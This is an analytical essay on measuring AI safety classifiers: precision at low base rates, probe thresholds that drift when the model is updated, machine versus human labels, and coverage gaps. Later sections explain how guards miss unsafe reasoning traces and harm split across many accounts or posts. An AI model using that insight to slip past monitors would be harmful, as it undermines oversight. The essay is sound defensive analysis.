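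| Share of texts that are violations | Precision, false positive rate of 4.3% | Precision, false positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2.7% (the hand count on Bluesky) | 37% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 15% |

Even if the first guard caught all 10,000 violations, its precision would rise only from 0.21% to 0.23%. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one wrongful flag per 11,000 acceptable exchanges.

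The first guard could still be useful on the video game forum. Suppose the forum gets 10,000 posts a day, 3% of them ask for cheating software, and a guard has the same error rates for that norm. It would flag about 690 posts, about 270 of them correctly. One moderator could check all the flagged posts in two hours.

Wrongful flags also add up for individual users. If they were randomly distributed, someone who sent 20 acceptable messages a day would have a 58% chance of at least one wrongful flag each day at a rate of 4.3%, and a 1% chance at 0.05%. In practice, the flags would probably be less evenly spread, so a nurse or a crime novelist might get one every hour while most people would rarely get one.

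### Why live traffic gives different rates

These calculations change the base rate but assume that the guard's error rates stay the same. They probably won't.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combined 18 datasets for testing detectors of malicious prompts. Of about 105,000 prompts, 47% were malicious, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless ones. The share of malicious prompts doesn't directly affect the false positive rate, which counts only acceptable texts, but the choice of acceptable texts does. Many benchmarks include harmless questions that look dangerous, so a guard should produce fewer false positives on ordinary traffic, where most messages look nothing like a violation. Other benchmarks use harmless texts that are tidier than what real users write, which can make a guard look much better than it is.

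*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports an extreme case of false positives in an experimental jailbreak detector. At a threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic harmless conversations, the detector flagged 90.85% of real harmless ones. A company that relied on the synthetic test and blocked every flagged conversation would have blocked about nine in ten harmless conversations.

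The false negative rate can also change, because users may write violations unlike those in the benchmark. Wrong labels may account for part of the rate measured on the benchmark.

When violations are rare, an operator can estimate the live false positive rate without labeling any exchanges. If a guard flags 4.3% of all exchanges and no more than 0.1% could plausibly be violations, then at least 4.2% of all exchanges are wrongly flagged. Misses are much harder to measure. In the example above, the 950 missed violations are among 96 million unflagged exchanges, so a reviewer who picked unflagged exchanges at random would read about 100,000 for each miss found.

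### An audit of a pretraining classifier

Rare violations cause the same problem when developers classify training data. Minder and colleagues chose documents for their reflections using Maini and colleagues' classifier, which scores text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They then had 975 documents with a score of 5 rated again. Only 2.7% were confirmed as severe, and 61% were rated benign (0 or 1).

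The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a person to do the re-rating, so the 2.7% measures how often Claude agreed with a classifier that had learned from GPT-4's labels. If Claude was too lenient, the classifier's real precision is higher than the audit suggests. But leniency can't explain all of the disagreement, because the typical false positives included source code, chemical safety data sheets, search engine spam, and domain ownership records.

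The classifier looks much better when judged by its false positive rate. It rated about 1% of all documents as severe (a score of 5), and nearly all of those ratings were wrong, so its false positive rate was about 1%, which would be excellent on most benchmarks. Precision was low mainly because severe documents are so rare. The audit suggests that they make up about 0.04% of the collection, not counting any that the classifier scored below 3.

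Minder and colleagues accepted the low precision because a wrongly flagged document only gained an unnecessary reflection, whereas a missed harmful document got no reflection unless it was in the random sample of documents classified as harmless. They therefore set the cut-off for harmful text at only 3, although Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3.

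The number of harmful documents the classifier missed is unknown, because both audit samples came only from documents with scores of at least 3. Within this flagged group, the classifier rarely underestimated severity. Claude rated only three of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4 as severe.

The filter used on the comparison model's training data removed a good deal of harmless text along with the harmful text. The model's results therefore show how well an imprecise filter works, and a more precise one might do better.

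### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

A guard's error rates can also change when the guard itself has not. Probes are particularly at risk because they read a language model's activations, which change whenever the developer updates the model.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with 16 public updates to language models. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model to recognize harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same probe, with the same threshold, on the new model. They repeated two of the updates with a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they trained five probes and randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one group for setting the threshold and another for measuring the result.

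They counted a threshold as having failed if the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

| Type of update | Tests | Rate at least doubled | Rate at least halved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a base model to its instruction-trained version | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| New releases of instruction-trained models, and steps in their training | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B, an open model, replaced the base version. For a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would mean about 15 million wrongful flags a day instead of 1 million.

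AUROC, a common measure of a classifier's quality, barely reflected the change. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, and it did not change by more than that in any of the 18 tests.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false positive rate also depends on where they lie in relation to the threshold. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate is

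1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the threshold, μ is the average harmless score, σ is the spread of the scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. Suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless alike. The order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but the threshold is now only 1.03 above the average harmless score, and the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts.

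Real updates also change the spread. Shire and Kim registered predictions about this before scoring the second group of updates. The new average and spread together accounted for the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% for the average alone.

In the test where the rate fell, a new release of an instruction-trained Mistral model cut it by about 95%. But the probe then caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. An operator could easily mistake the change for an improvement, because users would complain less and reviewers would have fewer flags to check.

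The first group of updates probably makes the problem look more common than it is, since few companies would put a guard on a base model and then swap in the instruction-trained version. The threshold failed in two of the four ordinary new releases in the second group. In one of them, the default prompt instructions also changed, so the model may not be the only cause. The last few steps of a model's training barely changed the rate. Shire and Kim also tested only their own probes, and a company may well retrain its probe for every release.

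A small change in the average rate can also hide a larger change on particular kinds of text. When Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini was replaced with Phi-3.5 Mini, the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

Training a model to be safer can raise a probe's false positive rate more than other training does. The researchers briefly trained Mistral further on different datasets and measured probes at many of its layers. After 25 steps, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with a general instruction dataset and 21 times its target with a safety dataset.

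The repair takes little work, as the operator only has to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false positive rate to within 2% of its target, on average, in all nine tests of the first group. It needs no new labels, but the operator has to know that the stored prompts are harmless. It also can't restore the probe's lost ability to detect harmful prompts. After the largest increase, the probe caught 35% of them at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

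The operator first has to notice the failure. Across all the layers tested in the first group, a check based on AUROC found only 1.9% of the failures. A check that estimated the false positive rate from the stored prompts, using the bell curve formula above, found 91.8%, but it also raised a false alarm in about a tenth of the cases where nothing had failed.

A guard that classifies text rather than the model's activations will give the same text the same score after the model is updated. But if the new model writes longer replies or discusses sensitive subjects more openly, the guard's inputs will change, and its error rates can change too.

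### Choosing a threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the Mistral example, the update had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught rose from 40% to 79%. For some norms, catching that many more harmful prompts would justify the extra false positives.

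In the earlier example of a service with 100 million exchanges a day, the guard at its current threshold wrongly flags 4.3 million acceptable exchanges and misses 950 violations daily. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.5% but caught only 70% of violations, the guard would wrongly flag 500,000 exchanges and miss 3,000 violations. The current threshold therefore catches 2,050 more violations but wrongly flags 3.8 million more exchanges, or about 1,850 for each extra violation caught. That may be worth it if the violations are usable instructions for a nerve agent, but almost certainly not if they are rude jokes.

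More generally, flagging a text makes sense if the probability that it is a violation is higher than

cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the operator should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a violation. The actual chance is usually much lower than the classifier's score suggests, because the classifier was trained on data with far more violations than real traffic. In HaloGuard's training data, 35% of the records are harmful. A score that indicates a 60% chance of harm in data like that indicates only about a 0.03% chance in traffic where 1 exchange in 10,000 is a violation. To flag at a 0.1% chance, the operator would have to set the score threshold at about 84%.

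The harm done by a wrongful flag also depends on what the system does next, so the same norm can need several thresholds: a low one for a second check by a larger classifier, a much higher one for refusing, and an even higher one for suspending an account. *HaloGuard 1.0* supports this by returning a category and a confidence score with each verdict. Its developers suggest that an application could automatically block content that the classifier confidently labels as cyber abuse, but send a less certain case of medical or legal advice to a larger classifier or a person.

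HaloGuard also has a separate threshold for each type of content. Thresholds for high-risk categories are set to catch more violations, while those for categories with many legitimate uses are set to produce fewer wrongful flags. The developers chose these thresholds using their own held-out data. An operator with different traffic or a different view of how serious a wrongful flag is would need to set them again.

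## Are machine-made labels as good as human ones?

Every error rate in the previous section depends on the labels in a test set. Recent models apply a detailed written policy about as consistently as people do, and sometimes more consistently. Correctness is much harder to establish than consistency, because researchers can usually compare labels only with other labels.

### Consistency and correctness

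Labels are consistent if different labellers give the same text the same verdict, and correct if that verdict matches what the norm means. Suppose the video game forum bans requests for cheating software, and its owner knows the right verdict on 100 posts. Three moderators label the posts. They all agree on 85, and their majority verdict is right on 95. Three models then label the same posts, but all three treat any question about anti-cheat software as a request for help with cheating, and 12 harmless posts contain such a question. The models all agree on 99 posts, but their majority verdict is right on only 88.

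A rule can be so mechanical that nobody could disagree about how to apply it, such as flagging every post that contains the word "aimbot". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that such rules are easy to replicate but usually fail to capture the concept being labelled. Rules that leave room for judgement capture it better, but labellers disagree more about how to apply them.

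Raw agreement can mislead too, because two labellers who never flag anything always agree. Researchers therefore often use a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two labellers disagree on 10% of texts. If each flags half of the texts, they would disagree on 50% by chance, so α is 0.8. If each flags only 6%, they would disagree on about 11% by chance, so α is 0.11. Even with an α of 1, the labellers could agree on labels that are wrong.

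Nakamura and colleagues compared people and models on texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, 13 language models and a group of crowd workers labelled 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Crowd workers did much worse. The texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the models, and clearer instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models. So when a person and a model disagree, either could be wrong, or the instructions may allow both answers.

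### People and models with the same rules

Berlin and Swanda (2026) made a similar comparison for content norms in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They used long constitutions for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. They work at Cisco AI Defense, the networking company's AI security group.

The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as a threat or sustained abuse. It also contains worked examples, rulings on edge cases and instructions on how cautious to be when unsure. Each conversation gets one label for the user's intent and another for its content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, only the intent counts as harassment.

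Four annotators applied the constitutions to 392 conversations from the HarmBench benchmark. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three of the annotators failed to agree with each other about intent, and did the same for three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). They report rates per 1,000 conversations, which the last two columns convert into approximate numbers of actual conversations.

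| | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | People, of 392 | Models, of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 | 118 | 33 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

For harassment, the models' advantage amounts to about two conversations. Their advantage for nonviolent crime is large, but requests about piracy may explain most of it. Berlin and Swanda list about 100 conversations similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which only one of the four annotators flagged. The constitution counts piracy as a nonviolent crime, but the researchers think the other three annotators followed their own view that it isn't really one.

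If the annotator who flagged these requests was in the trio, the requests account for about 100 of its 118 disagreements. Without them, the people would have disagreed on about 18 conversations and the models on at most 33. The result would then show that people repeatedly misapplied one rule, which is much weaker evidence that they can't follow long documents. The rule also depends on a subtle distinction, since the same constitution treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information.

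The researchers then tested whether detailed rules make models agree more often. Six models labelled conversations from WildChat, once with a one-paragraph definition of each category and once with the full constitution. The largest improvement was between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, where disagreements fell by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. The smallest was between Opus and Gemini on hateful content, where they fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

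Some of this improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations. Under the harassment constitution, labellers should flag a conversation only if all the required elements are unambiguously present, and in the smallest sample only 16 conversations counted as harassment. Two models that flag very few conversations will rarely disagree, and these figures don't correct for chance agreement.

The rules also help only if the model can follow them. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, still disagreed with Opus about harassing intent 5.9 times per 1,000 conversations. In 93% of the cases where they disagreed about whether to flag a conversation, Nano flagged it and Opus did not, often because Nano matched a harmful word without applying the exceptions.

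### Who was right?

In 91 cases, the human majority and the model majority disagreed on intent. Berlin and Swanda examined these cases to settle them and found two recurring mistakes by the human annotators. Some had filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, but failed to also label it as nonviolent crime. Others had flagged anything that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking for the required elements.

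The conclusion that models follow the rules more faithfully than people rests largely on this review. The researchers judged labels against their own constitutions, and they describe no blind or independent check. They also don't report how many of the 91 cases the models got wrong.

In this review, a label is correct if it follows from the constitution, but the constitution itself can be wrong. For example, one HarmBench request asks for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. One of the four annotators flagged it as hate speech. The constitution doesn't mention genocide denial, a gap that Berlin and Swanda acknowledge. Models that apply the constitution faithfully could all let this request through and be perfectly consistent.

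The harassment constitution had a larger gap. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and labelling based on it missed 65% of the harassment in the HarmBench reference labels. Of 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment, so people recognised violations that the rules left out. Revising the constitution raised the F1 score from 47 to 65, but the labelling still missed 48% of the harassment.

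People also remained responsible for the rules. Models drafted changes to the constitutions and looked for contradictions, while a person decided what each category meant and accepted, changed or rejected every edit. Many rulings on edge cases came from a workbook that the company's human reviewers had built up earlier. The models' consistency therefore depends on a lot of human labelling experience, even though no person has to label each new conversation.

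### Reading the rules or learning from examples

A model that reads a policy can be consistent but less accurate than a classifier trained on examples. OpenAI tested its policy-reading gpt-oss-safeguard models with several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them.

| | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
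| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on a single policy. If a model is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in its test, so the accuracy on a single policy can't be calculated from these results.

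For more complex risks, OpenAI suggests training a classifier on tens of thousands of good labels instead. It gives no figures for how much better this works. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, list one public example, a classifier with only 770 million parameters that was trained on ToxicChat's own human labels and scored an F1 of 82.2 on a 2024 version of the benchmark. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored lower, but they had only a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's policies, while the classifier had learned how ToxicChat's annotators label texts.

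The labels may not need to come from people. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an F1 of 83.5 on ToxicChat for the small HaloGuard, which was trained mostly on texts that a model wrote to specification. In its statement, OpenAI addresses the number and quality of the labels but doesn't specify who assigned them.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and machine training labels by training classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. One set learned from 3,800 comments, each labelled by one crowd worker, at a cost of $316. Another learned from 24,774 comments that GPT-5.2 labelled for $28. The second set did considerably better on test comments that people had labelled.

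This doesn't show that each GPT-5.2 label was better than a human one, since there were more than six times as many GPT-5.2 labels. But for a developer with a fixed budget, the total effect matters more than the quality of a single label.

The advantage depended on how the researchers asked the question. They first asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When they asked one overall question instead, the model flagged 30% of the comments rather than 22%, and the advantage disappeared. People also struggled with a single question. In an early trial, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 on a slightly different measure when they answered two questions. Similarly, some of the mistakes that Berlin and Swanda found might disappear if annotators answered a separate yes-or-no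 question for each category.

A more direct test of correctness compares people's and models' labels with those of experts on the policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how common violations are. Its model labeller came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy and 0.5% of their F1. The system's developers require such a check before they use the labeller for a new policy. The comparison still depends on the experts' judgment, though they are supposed to know what the policy means.

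### When the test labels are wrong

Benchmark labels can be wrong as well. *RSafe* (2025) reports 74% agreement among the 12 annotators of Aegis, one of the benchmarks used to test HaloGuard. Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes on such labels are bound to be cases where the right answer is disputed.

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their classifier disagreed with the labels on English benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the label was wrong in 731 of them, the classifier was wrong in 648, and 41 were too ambiguous to settle. The items wrongly labelled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Mislabelling accounted for about 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the small model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3%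 to 3.2%.

Many benchmark labels seem too strict, and *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. But HaloGuard's reviewers judged the labels by HaloGuard's own constitution. A joke about men may be acceptable under that constitution and still break a workplace chatbot's rules.

Labels can also look wrong because two projects define them differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of WildGuard, which has separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful reply and a refusal. Some replies begin with a refusal but then provide the harmful help. If a developer reduces the three labels to one verdict, the verdict on such a reply depends on how they are combined, even if every label is correct.

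Reviewing only the failures also makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier agrees with 900 of 1,000 test labels. A review of the 100 failures finds 50 wrong labels, so its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. But if 30 of the other 900 labels are also wrong, the classifier made the same 30 mistakes, and they were counted as correct. A review of all 1,000 labels would put its accuracy at 92%. HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures conservative because they left some failures unreviewed, but those figures also count any mistakes the classifier shares with the benchmark as correct answers.

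Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, changed labels on a much larger scale. They had collected 48,218 texts from public datasets and private company data to train and test a guard, but many of the labels seemed to depend on keywords. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel every text, which changed 20.9% of the labels. It changed 9,738 from violation to acceptable and only 341 from acceptable to violation.

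The 48,218 texts include the test set, so the test labels appear to have changed too. The guard was then trained and tested on Gemini's labels. On toxic texts, it had an F1 of 82.7, compared with 68.7 for WildGuard, which wasn't trained on them. Part of this lead may reflect closer agreement with Gemini's labels. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had provided the labels, but their guard has a milder version of the same advantage.

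### Correction or new error?

The number of changed labels doesn't reveal whether a dataset has improved. Suppose a model corrects 90% of the wrong labels in a dataset but also spoils 5% of the right ones. The result depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with:

| In a dataset of 10,000 labels | 8% wrong at first | 3% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before | 800 | 300 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 720 | 270 |
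| Right labels spoiled | 460 | 485 |
| Wrong labels after | 540 | 515 |

The same model improves the first dataset and damages the second. It corrects as many labels as it spoils when about 5.3% of the original labels are wrong. To know whether the model will improve a dataset, a developer has to estimate how often it spoils a correct label, which means checking some of its changes. Avinash and colleagues inspected samples of Gemini's changes over several rounds, but they don't report how many were mistaken.

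A labeller who doesn't know the existing label is a better check than one who does. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 texts from six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. About half of the texts were violations, so each model disagreed with roughly 8 to 10 of the 150 labels, or about 6%.

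That is far below the 21% that Gemini changed, although both collections include texts from WildGuard. The studies used different datasets, models and rules. Hu had the models apply each benchmark's own policy, whereas Avinash and colleagues fitted texts from many sources into four categories of their own. Some of Gemini's changes may therefore reflect a new definition rather than a mistake by the original annotators.

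The two models in Hu's test had an agreement of 0.92 with each other, slightly higher than their agreement with the existing labels. A few of the labels could be wrong, or the models could be making some of the same mistakes. Testing more models of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The wording of the question can also produce false corrections. Language models tend to accept the assumption in a question, so a model asked why a text is unsafe may find reasons even if the text is harmless. To test for this, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, and kept its explanation only if both answers matched the dataset's label. Both matched for 66% of Aegis 2.0, 67% of WildGuardMix and 86% of ToxicChat. Current models are probably harder to mislead this way, but a developer who asks only "Why is this label wrong?" still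 risks getting corrections to labels that were right.

Failures in this test can mean different things. If the model calls a prompt safe when asked why it is safe and unsafe when asked why it is unsafe, its answer is useless. If it rejects the dataset's label both times, the label should be rechecked. A person who knows the policy could then judge a mixture of disputed and undisputed texts without knowing which are which. Hakimi and colleagues did a similar blind check on their human labels. An expert relabelled 120 comments and matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous, so the mistakes were concentrated in comments on which the annotators had already disagreed.

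### Is disagreement an error?

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators can carry information, and Plank argued in 2022 that datasets should preserve it. Berlin and Swanda summarise this line of research, which objects to treating disagreement as a fault to remove. If five people judge a joke and three find it offensive, a majority vote records the same label as if all five had. A contested norm then appears settled in the dataset, even though replacing two of the annotators might have reversed the verdict.

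This objection is strongest for social conventions. If the people who share a convention disagree about a joke, expertise can't produce a single right answer. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but on only 56% to 69% of comments about the most contested ones. The majority labels alone would not show which topics were contested.

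Developers can keep this information. Davani and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's verdict separately, and it did at least as well as models trained on majority votes. Hakimi and colleagues also tested their classifiers against probabilities based on the individual votes, and GPT-5.2's labels still had an advantage.

A forum still has to either remove the joke or leave it up, and if each moderator follows a personal view, two users who post the same joke can be treated differently. Röttger and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish between labelling that records what people believe and labelling that applies one chosen rule. Berlin and Swanda want the second kind, so they treat disagreement as a sign that the rule needs more detail.

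More detail doesn't always make models agree, however. With the full constitutions, the three strongest models tested still disagreed 191 times on WildChat, and most of the cases the researchers checked were ambiguous. In one conversation, a user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own equipment "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus treated the request as educational, while the other five models flagged it as cybercrime. The constitution allows requests with a plausible lawful purpose but doesn't specify how suspicious a labeller should be.

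A company can apply a single rule and still keep a record of how its annotators voted. For example, it might remove posts that all of them consider violations and only attach a warning to posts they disagree about. The votes can also show that a rule doesn't match the views of the people it applies to.

Labels from models may not show where people disagree. For nonviolent crime, the three people in Berlin and Swanda's comparison disagreed with one another on about 118 conversations and the three models on about 33, so the models were unanimous on at least 85 of the conversations that divided the people. Cisco is entitled to count requests for pirated films as nonviolent crime, but if only models had labelled them, it might not have learned that three of its four annotators disagreed with that classification.

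## What do the classifiers fail to cover?

A test set measures only the kinds of text it contains, even if every label in it is right. A guard with a low error rate can therefore miss nearly every violation of a kind that is rare in its tests or absent from them. The share of violations that it misses in a test is a weighted average:

m = Σ s_k × m_k

Here s_k is the share of the test's violations that belong to kind k, and m_k is the share of those that the guard misses. Suppose a test has 1,000 violations, and 20 of them are requests for help with stalking a former partner. The guard misses 15 of the 20 but only 8% of the other 980, so it misses 9.3% overall. If it also missed only 8% of the stalking requests, the overall rate would be 8%, and few developers would notice the difference. If the test had no stalking requests, the overall rate would be 8% no matter how well or badly the guard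 handled them.

Separate scores for each kind of text are useful only if the test has enough examples of each kind. *TRACE* covers nine risk categories, ten attack strategies and two languages, so its roughly 1,140 unsafe prompts average about six per combination. If a guard misses two of six, its true miss rate for that combination could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

### Harms that no rule names

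A classifier usually learns from examples of the rules its developers wrote, so it may not catch anything else. Some guards leave out most harmful content on purpose. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, looks for jailbreaks and hidden instructions, whatever the subject of the request. Islam and Surdeanu list F1 scores for it and other guards on three benchmarks of harmful prompts:

| Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
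|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 8.5 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service in 2024 | 37.8 | 12.1 | 61.4 |
| GuardReasoner (8 billion parameters) | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |

OpenAI's service did best on ToxicChat, where much of the abuse falls under categories the service was built for, such as harassment and hate. Its low score on WildGuardMix probably has more than one cause, since that dataset also covers subjects such as privacy and misinformation, and many of its requests are disguised. A developer who writes test examples from the same list of rules as the training examples won't find such gaps.

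Rules can also leave out part of a harm they name. Cisco's harassment constitution, for example, left out invented claims about politicians. A long list, such as HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories, makes omissions less likely, but it still contains only what its developers thought of or their models generated.

Developers can also start from examples and derive rules from them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RePolicy* for a guard that checks agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file system. They compared more than 20,000 records of agent behaviour with their library of policies. When no policy covered a record, they refined an existing one, writing a new policy only if the record showed a distinct kind of operation. This method finds omissions only for harms that appear in the records, which were themselves written by a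 language model.

Real traffic contains harms that nobody thought to write down. A model with a broad idea of harm can help find them. Anthropic's self-assessment method, for example, caught cyberattacks without training on any examples of them. Such a model can run in the background and flag cases that no current rule covers.

The developer then has to change the rules and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new constitution and checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful content. It made the change to let more harmless questions through, so the case doesn't show how well the procedure works for harms the old rules missed.

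### Context that the classifier does not see

Suppose someone on the video game forum asks how one program can read another program's memory. A week later, the same person asks how games usually store the positions of players, and then how to draw shapes on top of a full-screen window. All three are ordinary programming questions, but together they cover most of what a cheating program needs to show opponents through walls. No single post contains anything that a classifier checking one post at a time should flag.

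Classifiers that read both sides of an exchange close part of this gap. They can still miss a plan that develops over many exchanges, and some guards don't read everything the model writes. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work through the problem before they answer. *TRACE* describes a model that was asked about hiding mace from airport security. It refused in its answer, but its trace explained ways to conceal the spray. If the product shows the trace to the user, a guard that reads only the answer misses the violation.

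To measure how well guards handle these traces, the benchmark's developers collected 5,000 sets of a prompt, a trace and an answer. They found 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. These shares are far higher than in normal use because two of the four models that wrote the traces and answers had been edited to stop refusing. The guards received the prompt with either the trace or the answer.

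| F1 | Prompts | Answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 guards | 75.8 | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |

WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard scored almost equally well on prompts, but WildGuard scored 25 points lower on traces. A developer who compared only their prompt scores could easily pick the wrong one. Even YuFeng-XGuard was poor at locating the unsafe passage in a trace. The words it picked out had an F1 of only 15 against the marked evidence, so a reviewer would still have to read most of a flagged trace.

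Harm spread over many accounts is harder to find, even when the classifier is equally accurate. Suppose a group of scammers sends 300 messages, a classifier has a 2% chance of flagging each one, and a reviewer looks at any account with three or more flags. If all the messages come from one account, the chance of a review is about 94%. If the group uses 100 accounts with three messages each, the chance that any of them reaches three flags is less than 0.1%.

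The remedy is to add up the flags of all users who may be working together. Anthropic already groups flags by organisation, but determined attackers can register several organisations. To link these organisations, a company needs information from outside the text, such as shared payment details, and using it makes the monitoring more intrusive.

Counting flags works only for harms that take many messages. For biological weapons, Anthropic considers sustained use of a model more dangerous than a single exchange. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is likely but objects that one specific problem may be holding an attacker back. If so, a single answer could solve it, and there would be no pattern to notice.

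### Languages and dialects

Seventeen of the 18 guards tested on *TRACE* scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, by 3.6 points of F1 on average. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69.1 on English and 57.4 on Chinese. Its combined score of 66.5 obscures most of this gap because English prompts evidently make up most of the test.

The Chinese half of the benchmark may be easier than the English half, since it isn't a translation of it. The three models that assigned most of the labels, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5, also come from Chinese companies, and guards from the same companies may apply similar standards of what is harmful in Chinese. Neither explanation accounts for Llama Guard 4, which was tested on the same benchmark. The larger PolyGuard, trained for 17 languages, performed best on prompts in both languages. This suggests that training data in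 a language is an effective remedy where developers can get it.

Chinese is a favourable case, because models learn from a great deal of Chinese text. The results are weak evidence of how well guards work in Amharic, Hausa or Yoruba. HaloGuard's developers had to switch off one of their checks on translated training data for these three languages. Translating an English test into them would run into the same problem, because if a text lost its harmful meaning in translation, a guard that correctly let it through would be marked wrong. A trustworthy test therefore needs people who speak the language.

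A classifier can also treat dialects of the same language differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined this for African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. One classifier they trained on a widely used set of labelled tweets flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with about 9% of those in English typical of white Americans. The annotators' labels had the same bias. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

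An overall error rate would barely show this. If 3% of the acceptable texts in a test are in African American English, and a classifier wrongly flags 46% of those and 9% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is 10.1%.

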